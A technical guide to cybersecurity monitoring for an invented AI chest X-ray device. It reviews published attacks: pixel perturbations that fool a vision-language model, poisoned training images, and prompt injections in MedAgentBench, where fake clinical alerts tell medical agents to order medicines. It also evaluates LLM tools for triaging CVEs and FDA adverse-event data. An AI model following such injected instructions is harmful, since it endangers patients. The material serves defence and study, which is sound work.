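A paper should get an open entry if its task, data or type of network matches the device's and an attacker could plausibly get the necessary access at some hospital. A different task alone isn't reason enough to dismiss a paper, because faint changes to an image exploit the way a network processes pixels, whatever the diagnosis. But Chang and colleagues warn that an attack designed for one type of medical image may not work on another. Nearly all the papers describe work done in a laboratory setting, so that shouldn't exclude a paper, but the entry should mention it.

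The question about access rules out more papers than the other questions. For example, Chang and colleagues tested an attack on federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their data. The attacker, who controlled the central server, added two layers to the model and recovered 308 of one participant's 400 chest X-rays from that participant's update. This is a serious result for anyone who trains models that way, but the maker of the invented device collected its training images in one place (another invented detail). The analyst can therefore record that reason, close the entry, and reopen it if the manufacturer changes its training method.

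### An attack with altered images

Chang and colleagues also attacked a vision-language model, which answers written questions about medical images. They used 900 question-and-answer pairs on X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. For each image, they picked a wrong answer and calculated how to change each pixel to make that answer more likely. They changed the pixels slightly in this way and repeated the process, keeping the total change to each pixel within 4/255 of the brightness range so the image looked the same to a person.

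The attack reduced the model's accuracy on X-rays from 70.0% to 16.7%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 76.3% of the time. The attack was less effective on MRI scans, where accuracy fell from 96.3% to 41.7%. In the researchers' illustration, the model calls a lung X-ray an MRI when asked what type of image it is. This mistake is much stranger than missing a collapsed lung, and a radiologist would notice it at once.

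For the invented device, the entry might begin like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Task | Different: the model answers questions about images |
| Data | Partly the same: X-rays, as well as CT and MRI scans |
| Access | All the model's parameters, and the ability to alter an image before the model receives it |
| Size of effect | Accuracy on X-rays fell from 70.0% to 16.7% |
| Setting | Laboratory |
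| Decision | Open: try the same method on the models in versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 |

The attack requires all the model's parameters, but this gives limited protection because every hospital has a copy of the model file on its server, and an intruder could take it from the least secure one. The manufacturer also has the parameters, so it can easily test its own models and use those results instead of the paper's figures.

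### The claim about 250 poisoned images

Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describes a hypothetical radiology model that misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients because an insider slipped about 250 altered images into its training set of a million. Nobody discovers the tampering for years. According to Abtahi, the case reflects real experiments in which 100 to 500 poisoned samples were enough to compromise a model, regardless of the size of the training set.

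Manufacturers need to know whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned training images or on their number. A larger training set dilutes the poisoned images, which offers some protection if the proportion matters. But if only the number matters, a million images are no safer than 10,000, and one technician could contribute enough poisoned images over a few weeks.

The references support some parts of the claim better than others. Abtahi cites five studies for the range of 100 to 500, but only one of them when the paper states separately that training set size makes no difference. Elsewhere it lists that study as evidence on language models, not medical images. For imaging models, it cites other work showing that small numbers of poisoned samples can succeed, which is a weaker claim. Abtahi gives the radiology scenario only medium confidence, the label it uses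 for scenarios based on similar studies in related fields. The case of 250 images in a million is therefore an extrapolation to radiology, but it is reasonable to guard against such an attack.

The analyst should open an entry for poisoning, mark the 250-image case as hypothetical, and cite the original imaging experiments for any figures. The next step is to find out who could have added or relabelled images at the six hospitals that supplied them for training.

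### Attacks on medical language models

A language model that reads text from outside sources can process part of it as an instruction. Chang and colleagues tested this on medical agents, language models that can look up and change patient records. They used MedAgentBench, a simulated records system with 300 clinical tasks, and inserted false messages into the data that the system returned. One message imitated an urgent clinical alert, and another was made to look like it came from a doctor. Both included an instruction to order a medicine before continuing with the task.

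The attack often worked, but the results depended on the model and the wording of the injected message. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-nano completed far fewer of their tasks when given either a false alert or a message from a supposed doctor. GPT-5-mini did better with both, and GPT-5.1 resisted the false alert better than the supposed doctor's message. A manufacturer therefore can't rely on a test with a single injected message, or on results from before its provider changed the model.

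Version 3.0 of the invented device sends the doctor's written request to a language model, so anyone who can add text to that request could try the same trick. But the language model can't order medicines or change the flag on the X-ray. The worst likely result is a false one-line summary, which could still mislead a hurried radiologist.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models still answered exam questions correctly after the questions were made harder, which is easy to confuse with testing for prompt injection. For each model, AI agents took 100 questions it had answered correctly and added irrelevant details, reversed the question or inserted an impossible vital sign. The agents had up to five rounds to produce a wrong answer. The median failure rate was 94%, and the most robust model, o4-mini, failed 69% of the time. Because one wrong answer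 in five rounds counts as a failure, these are worst-case figures, not error rates that a hospital should expect. They also concern models that companies have since replaced. The study is relevant to version 3.0 mainly as a source of test cases, since real requests from doctors also contain irrelevant details and typing errors.

Tests on real products are rarer. Chang and colleagues cite a March 2026 Axios report that researchers had tricked a bot that prescribes medicines. That test was closer to real use than a benchmark, but it was still a demonstration and not an attack on a patient.

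### How much these attacks matter in practice

A manufacturer with one security analyst may reasonably question whether tracking this research deserves the analyst's time, because criminals already use ordinary flaws to harm hospitals. Chang and colleagues point to ransomware that enters through PACS servers and old versions of Windows, and to an Illinois hospital that could not submit insurance claims after an attack. Their evidence on attacks against clinical models comes mainly from experiments, partly because patient data is private and nobody can ethically attack a working hospital. An intruder who can alter images on the network can also delete them or lock the server for ransom, and neither requires knowledge of neural networks.

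Those who take model attacks more seriously reply that hospitals would not recognize them. Abtahi argues that a poisoned model's errors could resemble existing inequalities in care or a change in the patient population, and estimates that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months. That estimate is a judgement, because there are no documented cases to measure. Attackers might also choose this method because it is hard to notice. A radiologist might spot a swapped X-ray, but not one whose pixels have been changed by 1%. Some potential attackers already have access. In a US fraud case that Chang and colleagues cite, the 193 defendants included 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals. The case is evidence of a motive to falsify medical data, but not of attacks on models.

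The available evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Chang and colleagues asked 106 American health workers to rate the feasibility of various attacks on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave an average rating of 5.18 to a cybercriminal altering a model's input data and 2.40 to a patient doing the same. These are opinions, and few of the participants had used AI for medical imaging. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study that counted 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database and found that convolutional networks were among the most frequent targets. That count covers all industries, and ATLAS includes exercises by researchers as well as malicious attacks.

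The lack of documented attacks would be stronger evidence if hospitals were looking for them. A hospital could compare a sample of the images the device received with the originals on the X-ray machines to reveal any changes made in transit. If many hospitals did this for a year and found nothing, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. Poisoning is harder to rule out because the altered images are in the training data, and the device may behave normally until it receives an image containing the right trigger.

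For the invented device, the access an attack requires is probably the best guide to how the analyst should divide their time. To deceive the model with an altered X-ray, an outsider would usually first have to exploit an ordinary flaw in an X-ray machine, the PACS or the network. Fixing those flaws also protects the model, so the analyst should spend most of their time on them. But network patches won't stop poisoned training images or hidden instructions, which can arrive through people and documents the hospital trusts.

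## Automated searching with language models

An analyst who follows the CVE list and the research literature spends much of their time reading irrelevant entries and papers. Language models can do some of this reading. One research group has published two tools for ML-enabled medical devices. MedAIScout looks for papers on attacks against a device's model, and SAMD looks for CVEs in the software and equipment around the model. Both can save time, but their published tests are weaker evidence than the headline figures suggest.

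### How MedAIScout finds papers

In *MedAIScout* (2024), Dharmalingam and Mitra first gave ChatGPT a device's description and asked it for relevant papers. ChatGPT invented some results and gave different answers on different runs. The researchers then divided the job into three steps and had a person check the results in between. Current models are much better, so the original failure is mostly of historical interest, but dividing the job this way is still a good idea because it shows where a search went wrong.

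MedAIScout first extracts what the device does, what data it processes and what type of model it contains from the device's public FDA summary. It gives the summary, one paragraph at a time, to DistilBERT, a small language model that answers a question by copying a phrase from the text. The user deletes obvious errors, such as half-words from a badly formatted PDF. Llama 3, a larger model that runs on the user's own computer, then picks out the machine-learning terms and repairs broken phrases.

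The researchers seem to have misunderstood the training data when they chose a version of DistilBERT. They picked one trained on questions that always have an answer in the text, and rejected one trained on a later set of questions because they thought that version would answer even unanswerable ones. In fact, the later set includes unanswerable questions so that models learn to give no answer. Most paragraphs of an FDA summary don't mention the type of model, so the choice probably left the user with more irrelevant answers to delete.

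In the second step, MedAIScout searches Google Scholar for attacks on the type of model. If the device summary doesn't name the model type, it searches by the device's function and data instead. The user removes papers with clearly irrelevant titles, and Llama 3 labels each attack in the remaining abstracts as training-time (such as poisoning) or inference-time (such as evasion). In the third step, Llama 3 compares each abstract with the device summary and classifies the paper as relevant or irrelevant, with a short reason.

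If the public summary of the invented device said only "deep learning", MedAIScout would search for attacks on software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays, but not for flaws in DenseNet-121, the device's base model, because no public document would name it. The manufacturer's analyst could add the name to improve the search.

### MedAIScout's results for five devices

Dharmalingam and Mitra tried the tool on five FDA-authorized devices. Each run took 10 to 20 minutes, mostly because of pauses they had added to avoid overloading websites. Four of the five public descriptions didn't give the type of model. The tool found relevant papers for four devices. For the fifth, which estimates how well the heart pumps, it found none, and the researchers also found none when they searched by hand.

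Their results table shows two papers for each of the four devices, one labelled as a training-time attack and one as an inference-time attack. Several of the eight are wrong in some way:

- A paper by Al-Zu'bi and colleagues is not about an attack at all. It proposes an efficient way to process 3D medical images over a secure network. Llama 3's own comment calls it "not directly applicable", yet it stayed in the table.
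- A paper by Yilmaz on altered mammograms has the training-time label, although the attack happens when the model is in use.
- Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021), in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, test how well models withstand altered images. Their paper has the training-time label too.
- Papers by Ziller and colleagues and by Kaissis and colleagues have the inference-time label, but mainly describe ways to protect patients' privacy while training a model.

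That leaves three papers that are about attacks and are correctly labeled. The result of four devices out of five still holds, but only barely, because each of the four has at least one paper about attacks. For the software that outlines organs on CT scans, that paper is a general one from 2017 on making neural networks resist altered inputs.

A wrong label can, for example, lead an analyst to investigate the training images when the models already in hospitals need testing. An analyst who kept only papers labelled as inference-time attacks would also have missed the mammogram paper, which is probably the most useful result for the breast-imaging device.

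The test doesn't show how many relevant papers the tool missed, because nobody compiled a full list for comparison. Mitra and colleagues suggest running MedAIScout throughout a device's life to find new attacks. This is sensible as long as the analyst doesn't treat an empty result as proof that no new attacks exist.

### How SAMD finds and filters CVEs

Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, look for ways to carry out false data injection through a device's peripherals. The user supplies a description of the device, a map of its components and data flows, and the type of model with its known attacks, which can come from MedAIScout. The tool then works in four steps:

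1. **List the technologies.** Two language-processing models, one of them GPT-4o, extract the names of protocols, operating systems, libraries and other technologies from the device's documents. SAMD deletes any name that doesn't appear word for word in the documents, which is a cheap and effective protection against invented names.
2. **Fetch CVEs.** SAMD searches the CVE list for each technology and takes the ten newest entries.
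3. **Filter them.** GPT-4o receives one CVE at a time and answers only "yes" or "no". It should answer "yes" if an attacker could plausibly use the flaw to insert, alter or fake data that reaches the model.
4. **Draft attack scenarios.** For each remaining CVE, GPT-4o outlines how an attacker might get from the flaw to a wrong output, and what this could do to the patient. The instructions forbid exploit code.

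The filter excludes many flaws that a vulnerability record has to include. GPT-4o is instructed to reject flaws that only reveal information or crash a system. For the invented device, that would exclude a flaw that lets an outsider crash the DICOM receiver, even though the hospital would then get no flags. It would also exclude a flaw like the one in the insulin user's smartphone, which helps an attacker only by revealing data. A "no" from SAMD therefore means only that GPT-4o found no direct route to false data injection, and the analyst still has to consider whether the CVE matters for other reasons.

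### What SAMD's test supports

Hallajiyan and colleagues tested SAMD on five authorized devices. The last column of this table converts their percentages into numbers of scenarios.

| Device | CVEs kept by SAMD | Confirmed by the researchers | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav (insulin doses) | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| ABMD (bone density) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR v2.3 (diabetic eye disease) | 22 | 17 | 13 |
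| KIDScore D3 (embryo assessment) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs (pulse and breathing) | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 57 | 36 | 32 |

SAMD found all 30 technologies that the documents mentioned, which is a good result for extraction, but the documents left out a great deal. In a table of seven kinds of technology for each of five devices, 22 of the 35 cells are blank. None of the documents mentioned firmware, for example, so SAMD had no firmware to search for.

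SAMD fetched 165 CVEs for these technologies and kept 57. The researchers confirmed that 36 of the 57 could allow false data injection, so the filter's precision (the share of kept CVEs that are relevant) was 63.2%. The filter was useful, since the 36 confirmed CVEs made up only 22% of those fetched. The 36 included 14 flaws with no patch yet, three of them critical.

It is harder to judge recall, which is the share of relevant CVEs that the filter kept. The researchers checked a random 22 of the 108 rejected CVEs, found none that were relevant, and reported 100% recall for the sample. But a sample of 22 can easily miss a small number of mistakes. If 12 of the 108 were relevant, the chance of drawing 22 without any of them would be:

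(96 choose 22) ÷ (108 choose 22) ≈ 5.5%

If SAMD had missed 13 relevant CVEs, the chance of the sample containing none of them would be 4.2%. At the usual 95% level, the sample therefore rules out 13 or more misses but not 12. With 12 misses, SAMD would have kept 36 of 48 relevant CVEs, so its true recall could be anywhere from 75% to 100%. The researchers estimate that a person needs two minutes to judge a CVE, so they could have determined the recall by checking the other 86 in just under three hours.

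SAMD fetches only the ten newest CVEs that mention a technology, so even with perfect recall it would miss older ones. For a technology with frequent CVEs, all ten may be from the same week. All three versions of the invented device may contain the PyTorch flaw from April 2025, but SAMD wouldn't fetch it in December 2026 if ten newer CVEs mentioned PyTorch. The limit matters less for a small library like Unpix, or if the tool has run regularly since the device's release and someone has kept the results.

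The reported scenario accuracy of 95.3% is an average over devices, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. Across all scenarios, 32 of 36 (89%) were correct. Two other language models, GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the scenarios, and both had to approve every step. The researchers gave the generator only the 36 CVEs they had confirmed as relevant. In ordinary use, it would write scenarios for all 57 CVEs, and at most about 56% of the scenarios (32 of 57) would be both correct and based on a relevant flaw, unless a person removed the irrelevant CVEs first.

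The time savings also need correcting. The paper gives SAMD's running time as 5 seconds for each CVE and 12 more for each relevant one. For IDx-DR, with 54 CVEs and 22 that SAMD considered relevant, this comes to about 9 minutes. The paper reports about 3 minutes and doesn't explain the difference. It estimates 5.5 hours for the same work by hand, but that assumes a person would write scenarios for all 22. With scenarios for only the 17 that proved relevant, its formula gives about 4.6 hours. SAMD is far faster on any of these figures, and the time people spend checking its output matters more than the difference between the two running times.

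### Flaws matched to the wrong equipment

To choose between language models, Hallajiyan and colleagues first had each one write five example scenarios, four of them based on CVEs. These four CVEs show how a tool can go wrong when it matches flaws to devices by keyword.

The entry for IDx-DR lists the technology as "Linux Operating System" and the flaw as CVE-2019-0708. But CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-013* (2019) describes this as a flaw in Remote Desktop Services on older versions of Windows, including Windows 7. It could well affect the Windows 7 computer that comes with IDx-DR's camera. An analyst who trusted the label would check a Linux machine, find nothing wrong and might close the entry.

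The Wi-Fi example for d-Nav is a flaw in the SolaX Pocket WiFi 3 (NVD, *CVE-2023-35836 Detail*), an adapter that connects power inverters, according to the security blog yg.ht. The flaw reveals the Wi-Fi password to someone nearby, so SAMD's own filter should probably have rejected it. The "patient monitoring camera" for Oxehealth is a consumer baby monitor with a default password, as INCIBE's *CVE-2024-46959* (2024) shows. The flaw for ABMD's Ethernet connection is in the Linux driver for an old type of plug-in network card, and only someone who already has access to the computer can exploit it, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2023-1670*.

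These mismatches don't lower the 63.2% precision. All four CVEs have identifiers from before 2025, while 35 of the 36 confirmed CVEs are from 2025, so at least three of the four are outside the confirmed set. The mismatches are more worrying for what they suggest about how people check such scenarios. The researchers judged 96.2% of GPT-4o's steps in the five examples correct because they were assessing whether each step was feasible. A scenario can pass that test even if no hospital would connect the faulty product to the device.

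The researchers' sample output is closer to a real case because it concerns a program that displays DICOM images. They call the program a DICOM server, but CISA's *Santesoft Sante DICOM Viewer Pro* describes a viewer. An attacker needs local access and some action by a user. As with MicroDicom, an analyst would have to ask hospitals whether and where they use it.

### Newer models and better information

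Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would probably reduce mistakes in SAMD's filter, but the new model still couldn't find CVEs that SAMD never fetched or libraries missing from the documents. Recent studies suggest that better information about the product matters at least as much as a better model.

A CVE description rarely contains enough information to decide whether a product is affected. *SCARVA* (2026) notes that descriptions often omit the inputs and conditions that trigger a flaw. It also cites a study of scanners that compare an SBOM with vulnerability databases. In that study, most of the scanners' false alarms involved code the product never runs. If the invented device included Unpix but never used it to unpack images, such a scanner would still raise an alarm about the October flaw.

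*VEX-Bench* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell if a vulnerability in a dependency affects a project. The models were given the project's full source code and the vulnerability's CVE identifier, and could search the web and run commands. The name comes from VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange), a machine-readable format in which a manufacturer states whether a flaw affects its product, and why. Security experts had already judged the 75 cases, spending about 30 minutes on each, and found 22 projects affected. The table compares the two best models with two ordinary scanners.

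| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 72.7% |
| OSV-Scanner | 27.4% | 77.3% |
| Trivy | 26.0% | 59.1% |

The models raised far fewer false alarms than the scanners. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall accuracy, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, but it missed about six of the 22 affected projects per run, while Claude missed two or three. For the invented device, a missed flaw could leave 260 hospitals exposed, whereas a false alarm would take up perhaps half an hour of an analyst's time. Claude would therefore be the better first filter. Claude costs about $0.60 a case and GPT-5.5 about $1.08, so a manufacturer could afford to run both and have a person look at every CVE that either one flags.

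The benchmark is small, and results varied between runs. GPT-5.5's recall had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points over three runs, or about two of the 22 affected projects. Across four representative models, results were weakest for Python, the language of most of the invented device's libraries. The models were also better at deciding whether a project was affected than at explaining why one was not. Shi and colleagues note that source code can't show how each customer has set up the product.

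The most relevant experience comes from Siemens Healthineers, a medical device manufacturer with about 1,700 products that needs roughly 1.7 million vulnerability evaluations a month. *CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the company's past decisions about vulnerabilities. The model takes about a second per evaluation, while the company's experts averaged 194 seconds over a sample of 7,000. At that rate, doing all the evaluations by hand would take about 92,000 hours a month.

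The model scored 0.94 on test data when deciding whether a product was affected, but 0.86 on 10,000 evaluations after deployment, which involved new products and new flaws. Because there are only two possible answers, this score equals the share of correct decisions, so the model was wrong about 14% of the time after deployment. Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many of these errors were affected products that the model had cleared. An auditor would most want that number, because the company's experts give priority to results marked "affected" and may be late to find products that were wrongly cleared.

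The model also omitted or invented software names, affected versions and recommended updates in the comments it wrote for staff and customers. A hospital that receives the wrong version number might install an update that doesn't fix the flaw. A person or ordinary software should therefore check each name and version against the SBOM and the supplier's notice.

Models are even less reliable when they rate how severe a flaw is. In *From Description to Score* (2025), Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues had models score more than 31,000 CVEs and found that missing context led to systematic errors. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) warns that a model that consistently exaggerates severity can change the order in which staff fix flaws without anyone noticing. In *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), the best of four older models recommended the right priority in only about 54% of cases. Analysts can use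 these tools to find candidates but should not let them set priorities.

### Using these tools safely

For the invented device, exact matching should come first. A database search for `pkg:pypi/unpix` is cheaper and more reliable than a language model's opinion on whether the device contains Unpix. Language models are more useful for CVEs without product data, for advisories about peripherals, and for research papers. The following rules would make their mistakes easier to find:

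1. Give the tool the manufacturer's own SBOM, model description and list of peripherals, not just public summaries. If the model runs on another company's servers, check first that the contract protects confidential information.
2. Run it on a schedule, at least weekly, and fetch everything published or changed since the last successful run instead of a fixed number of entries. The first run should cover the whole period for which the device's components have existed.
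3. Besides the query, save the instructions, the model's version and settings, the input and the answers. SAMD's developers used a setting that makes answers vary somewhat, so the same CVE might pass the filter one week and fail the next.
4. Offer "unclear" as an answer as well as "yes" and "no", and send unclear items to a person.
5. Have a person confirm the product, version and conditions of every accepted item in the original source before anyone writes a scenario.
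6. Have a person check a random sample of rejected items, and all rejected items that concern the most exposed parts of the device.
7. Include a few CVEs and papers with known answers in each run, such as the October flaw. Repeat the whole set whenever the model or the instructions change.
8. Don't let the tool close entries or contact hospitals, because a CVE description or a web page could contain a prompt injection.

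Checking rejected items takes the most discipline, because nearly all of them will be irrelevant. The log entry below shows what one weekly run might look like, using only invented numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 7 December 2026; covers changes since 30 November |
| Candidates | 310 CVEs without a package match |
| Model's answers | 85 "yes" or "unclear", 225 "no" |
| Accepted items checked | All 85; 31 relevant |
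| Rejected items checked | All 14 about DICOM software or updates, and a random 25 of the other 211 |
| Mistakes found | One: a flaw that crashes a DICOM receiver, rejected because it doesn't alter data |
| Action | Add the flaw to the vulnerability record; change the instructions; run the filter again on all saved "no" answers |

At two minutes each, the 124 checks take about four hours, compared with more than ten hours to read all 310 CVEs. One weekly sample of 25 rejected CVEs is too small to prove much, but after 12 weeks the analyst will have checked 300 chosen at random. If none of them was relevant and nobody changed the model or the instructions during that time, probably fewer than 1% of rejected CVEs are relevant. With 211 rejections a week, that could still mean about two missed CVEs a week, so a manufacturer that can't accept this should check a larger sample or have a second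 model read the rejected CVEs.

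## Learning from recalls, adverse-event reports and device logs

Vulnerability databases and research papers describe possible problems with a device, while recalls and adverse-event reports describe problems that occurred in use. A manufacturer's own logs can reveal such problems sooner. An attack may leave traces in the recalls, reports or logs, but they usually look like signs of an ordinary fault.

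### What the FDA's two databases contain

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes from the market a device that violates the FDA's rules. The correction can be a software update, so hospitals may not have to return the device. The FDA's recall database goes back to November 2002. According to Mitra and colleagues, each record gives the product, the number of units, the recall class (Class I is the most serious), the cause, and the manufacturer's description of the problem and remedy.

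Recall records can appear weeks after the manufacturer acts. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ZOLL Powerheart G5* (2025) shows that the company started recalling the defibrillator on 13 February and the FDA posted the recall on 12 March. The FDA's early alerts often appear sooner. In June 2026 it published one about Insulet's insulin pumps four weeks before the recall notice.

The second database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), holds reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The reporting duties, set out mainly in the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, differ by organization:

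- Manufacturers report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again.
- Importers report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and the manufacturer, and malfunctions to the manufacturer only.
- Hospitals report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.
- Distributors only have to keep records of incidents, according to the FDA's *eMDR* page.

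Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily, and a hospital has no duty to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. If a device misses a collapsed lung and a radiologist finds it ten minutes later, the manufacturer may never hear about the error.

### Searching for a device and its competitors

A search by product code finds competitors as well as the device itself. The FDA gives each type of device a three-letter code, and the codes for radiology triage software are QAS and QFM, according to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. MAUDE's own search page covers only the last ten years and returns at most 500 records, as Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), in *A Medical Device Manufacturer’s First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring*, explain. The FDA's programming interface, openFDA, has reports from about 1992 onwards and suits a scheduled search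 better. This query to its adverse-event section counts the reports for one code by type of event:

`search=device.device_report_product_code:QFM+AND+date_received:[20250101+TO+20261205]&count=event_type.exact`

The analyst repeats the query for QAS, removes the `count` part to read the reports, and searches the recall section with `search=product_code:QFM`. The X-ray machines and PACS have their own codes and need separate searches. A text search for words such as "ransomware", "unauthorized" and "malware" may find reports whose codes don't refer to security.

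*Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) is a good model for this work. The researchers searched by product code for reports on catheters that remove blood clots, fetched every page of results (8,617 reports) and archived the queries so others could repeat them.

The number of reports can differ from the number of events because some reports summarize several events. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in The BMJ which found that 11% of summary reports wrongly gave the number of events as one, hiding nearly 12,000 events. An analyst should therefore add up the "Number of Events Summarized" field and treat the total as a minimum.

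The FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single system for all the products it regulates. In March 2026 the FDA planned to finish by the end of May, but its *eMDR System Enhancements* page gave 27 July as the date for switching manufacturers' electronic device reports. openFDA still worked after that date, with data that the FDA (2026) had updated on 29 September. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the duty to report has not changed. However, a monitoring plan that names only MAUDE needs updating, and the analyst should run the same search in both systems while both exist.

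### Why these databases seldom reveal attacks

The FDA built this reporting system to find devices that hurt people or break. A report depends on someone noticing a problem, connecting it with the device and writing it down, and an attacker who alters an X-ray tries to keep anyone from noticing.

In a count of reports in the FDA's data from 29 April to 27 August 2026, the most common problem code was for implants that failed to fuse with bone, used 172,790 times. None of the 100 most common codes names a security problem. The hundredth was used 2,146 times, so any code for intrusions was used no more often than that. Reporters chose "Computer Operating System Problem" 16,052 times and "Wireless Communication Problem" 52,109 times, and reports under either code could include attacks that nobody investigated.

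The FDA warns that adverse-event reports cannot establish how often a problem occurs, whether it is becoming more common, or whether one device is worse than another. Many events go unreported, most reports are not verified, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. If a competitor has 40 reports and the invented device has four, the competitor may have ten times as many customers, or staff who report more carefully.

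### What the reports on ML-enabled devices show

Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460 adverse events for ML-enabled devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8% involved injuries. About 60.7% of the reported problems concerned poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negatives. The most common problem was "Poor Quality Image", with 421 reports. "False Negative Result" had 103, and 295 reports listed no problem.

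The 60.7% is hard to reproduce from the researchers' list of the most common problems. The categories that seem to fit add up to 677, which is 65% of the 1,044 problems listed but only 46% of the 1,460 events. By either measure, bad data and missed findings are a large part of what users report.

This does not measure the share of events that attackers caused. In one report, a heart monitor missed an irregular rhythm because of a Bluetooth fault, but someone deliberately disrupting the connection could have produced the same report. Mitra and colleagues caution that finding the cause of an event takes a deeper investigation. The reports show that wrong inputs reach these devices in ordinary use and sometimes affect patients, so it makes sense to check inputs whether or not anyone is attacking.

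Recalls can be more informative about security because the manufacturer has to give a reason. The group found two recalls of insulin pumps over possible security flaws, one affecting over 90,000 users and the other over 64,000 pumps. The reason given for the second was that a stranger nearby might be able to connect wirelessly and change the insulin delivery, not that anyone had done so.

Newer studies suggest that adverse-event reports fail to warn of some faults, even ordinary ones. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days on the market. For 22 of the 43, the researchers found no report in MAUDE and no safety notice in any of the 18 European countries they checked. They searched by product and company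 name, so they may have missed misspelled entries. For the other 21, they found a report or notice but did not record whether it came before the recall, so the share of recalls with an early warning could be well below half.

The invented device is software-only, and software-only products had fewer recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of 664 software-only products (2.1%), compared with 29 of 239 (12.1%) that combined software with hardware. Among recalled devices, the most common problems concerned how people used the device (12), its software (11) and its output (10).

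*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices and counted 489 events, far fewer than Mitra and colleagues found. The events were 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, and they involved just 36 devices. It is therefore normal for an AI-enabled device to have no reports, and a manufacturer can't use their absence as evidence that its product is secure.

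### Signals from devices in use

A manufacturer might hope that radiologists would notice if its software began to fail. In April 2026 the FDA rejected that argument when a petitioner used it to seek an exemption from premarket review. As Carey reports, the agency replied that nobody may know whether the software was right about a patient until after a misdiagnosis. Logs can reveal a change across hundreds of patients that no doctor would see in one. For the invented device, five kinds are worth collecting:

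| Signal | What to record | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Image size, brightness, view, X-ray machine model, share of files rejected | New equipment or settings; altered or malformed images |
| Output rates by site | Images received, share flagged, spread of the model's scores | Different patients; lost images; a changed model or threshold |
| Failed logins | Account, time, source address | A forgotten password; someone guessing passwords |
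| File checks | Hashes of the model, program and configuration files | An unrecorded update; tampering |
| Complaints | The user's own words, time, device version | Problems that the other signals miss |

The first two rows also reveal drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or performance. Even a locked model, whose files don't change, can drift when hospitals buy new machines or treat different patients. Comparing each hospital with its own past works better than using one limit for all 400, since a trauma centre will have more patients with collapsed lungs than a clinic that screens healthy workers.

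An intruder who replaces the model can also replace the program that checks the model's hash. The device should therefore send its logs promptly to a separate machine, such as the hospital's log server, and a service engineer should sometimes check the files with a trusted tool.

### Privacy and hospital networks

The image itself is the most useful evidence for an investigation and the hardest for a manufacturer to obtain. Removing the patient's name from the DICOM header may not anonymize the image if the examination date and a rare condition still identify the person. Login records also contain information about staff. Privacy law and the hospital's contract will usually limit what the manufacturer may copy and how long it may keep the copies.

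Much of the analysis can happen on the hospital's server instead. The device can send daily totals, such as 70 images received and three flagged, with a brightness histogram for each X-ray machine. Weekly totals would be safer for a small hospital because a daily count of one may identify a particular patient. Totals can show that the flag rate fell, but not which images changed, so the hospital should keep the detailed logs long enough for its own staff to investigate.

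Some hospitals block all outgoing connections from the server. The manufacturer may then receive logs only when an engineer visits or a technician exports a file, perhaps every three months. At those hospitals, the device should show warnings locally. The manufacturer should also record which hospitals send no logs, so that nobody mistakes missing logs for a lack of problems.

### A fall in the alert rate

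Suppose that one hospital's device has flagged 4% of chest X-rays for years, then flags only 50 of the latest 2,000, or 2.5%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) At the old rate, the analyst would expect 80 flags. If the images are independent, the standard deviation is:

√(2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 8.8

The result is 30 flags below the expected number, or about 3.4 standard deviations. The exact binomial probability of 50 or fewer flags is about 1 in 6,000, so chance looks like a poor explanation.

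Chance is a more plausible explanation for the fall than it first appears, for two reasons. First, hospitals often X-ray a patient with a collapsed lung repeatedly, so flags come in clusters. If every patient had two X-rays with the same result, the 2,000 images would amount to only 1,000 independent ones, and the probability of a fall this large by chance would rise from 1 in 6,000 to about 0.7%. Counting each patient once avoids this problem. Second, if the manufacturer tests all 400 hospitals every month, it performs 4,800 tests a year. Even at 1 in 6,000, it should expect nearly one false alarm of this size annually. The fall therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove that anything has changed.

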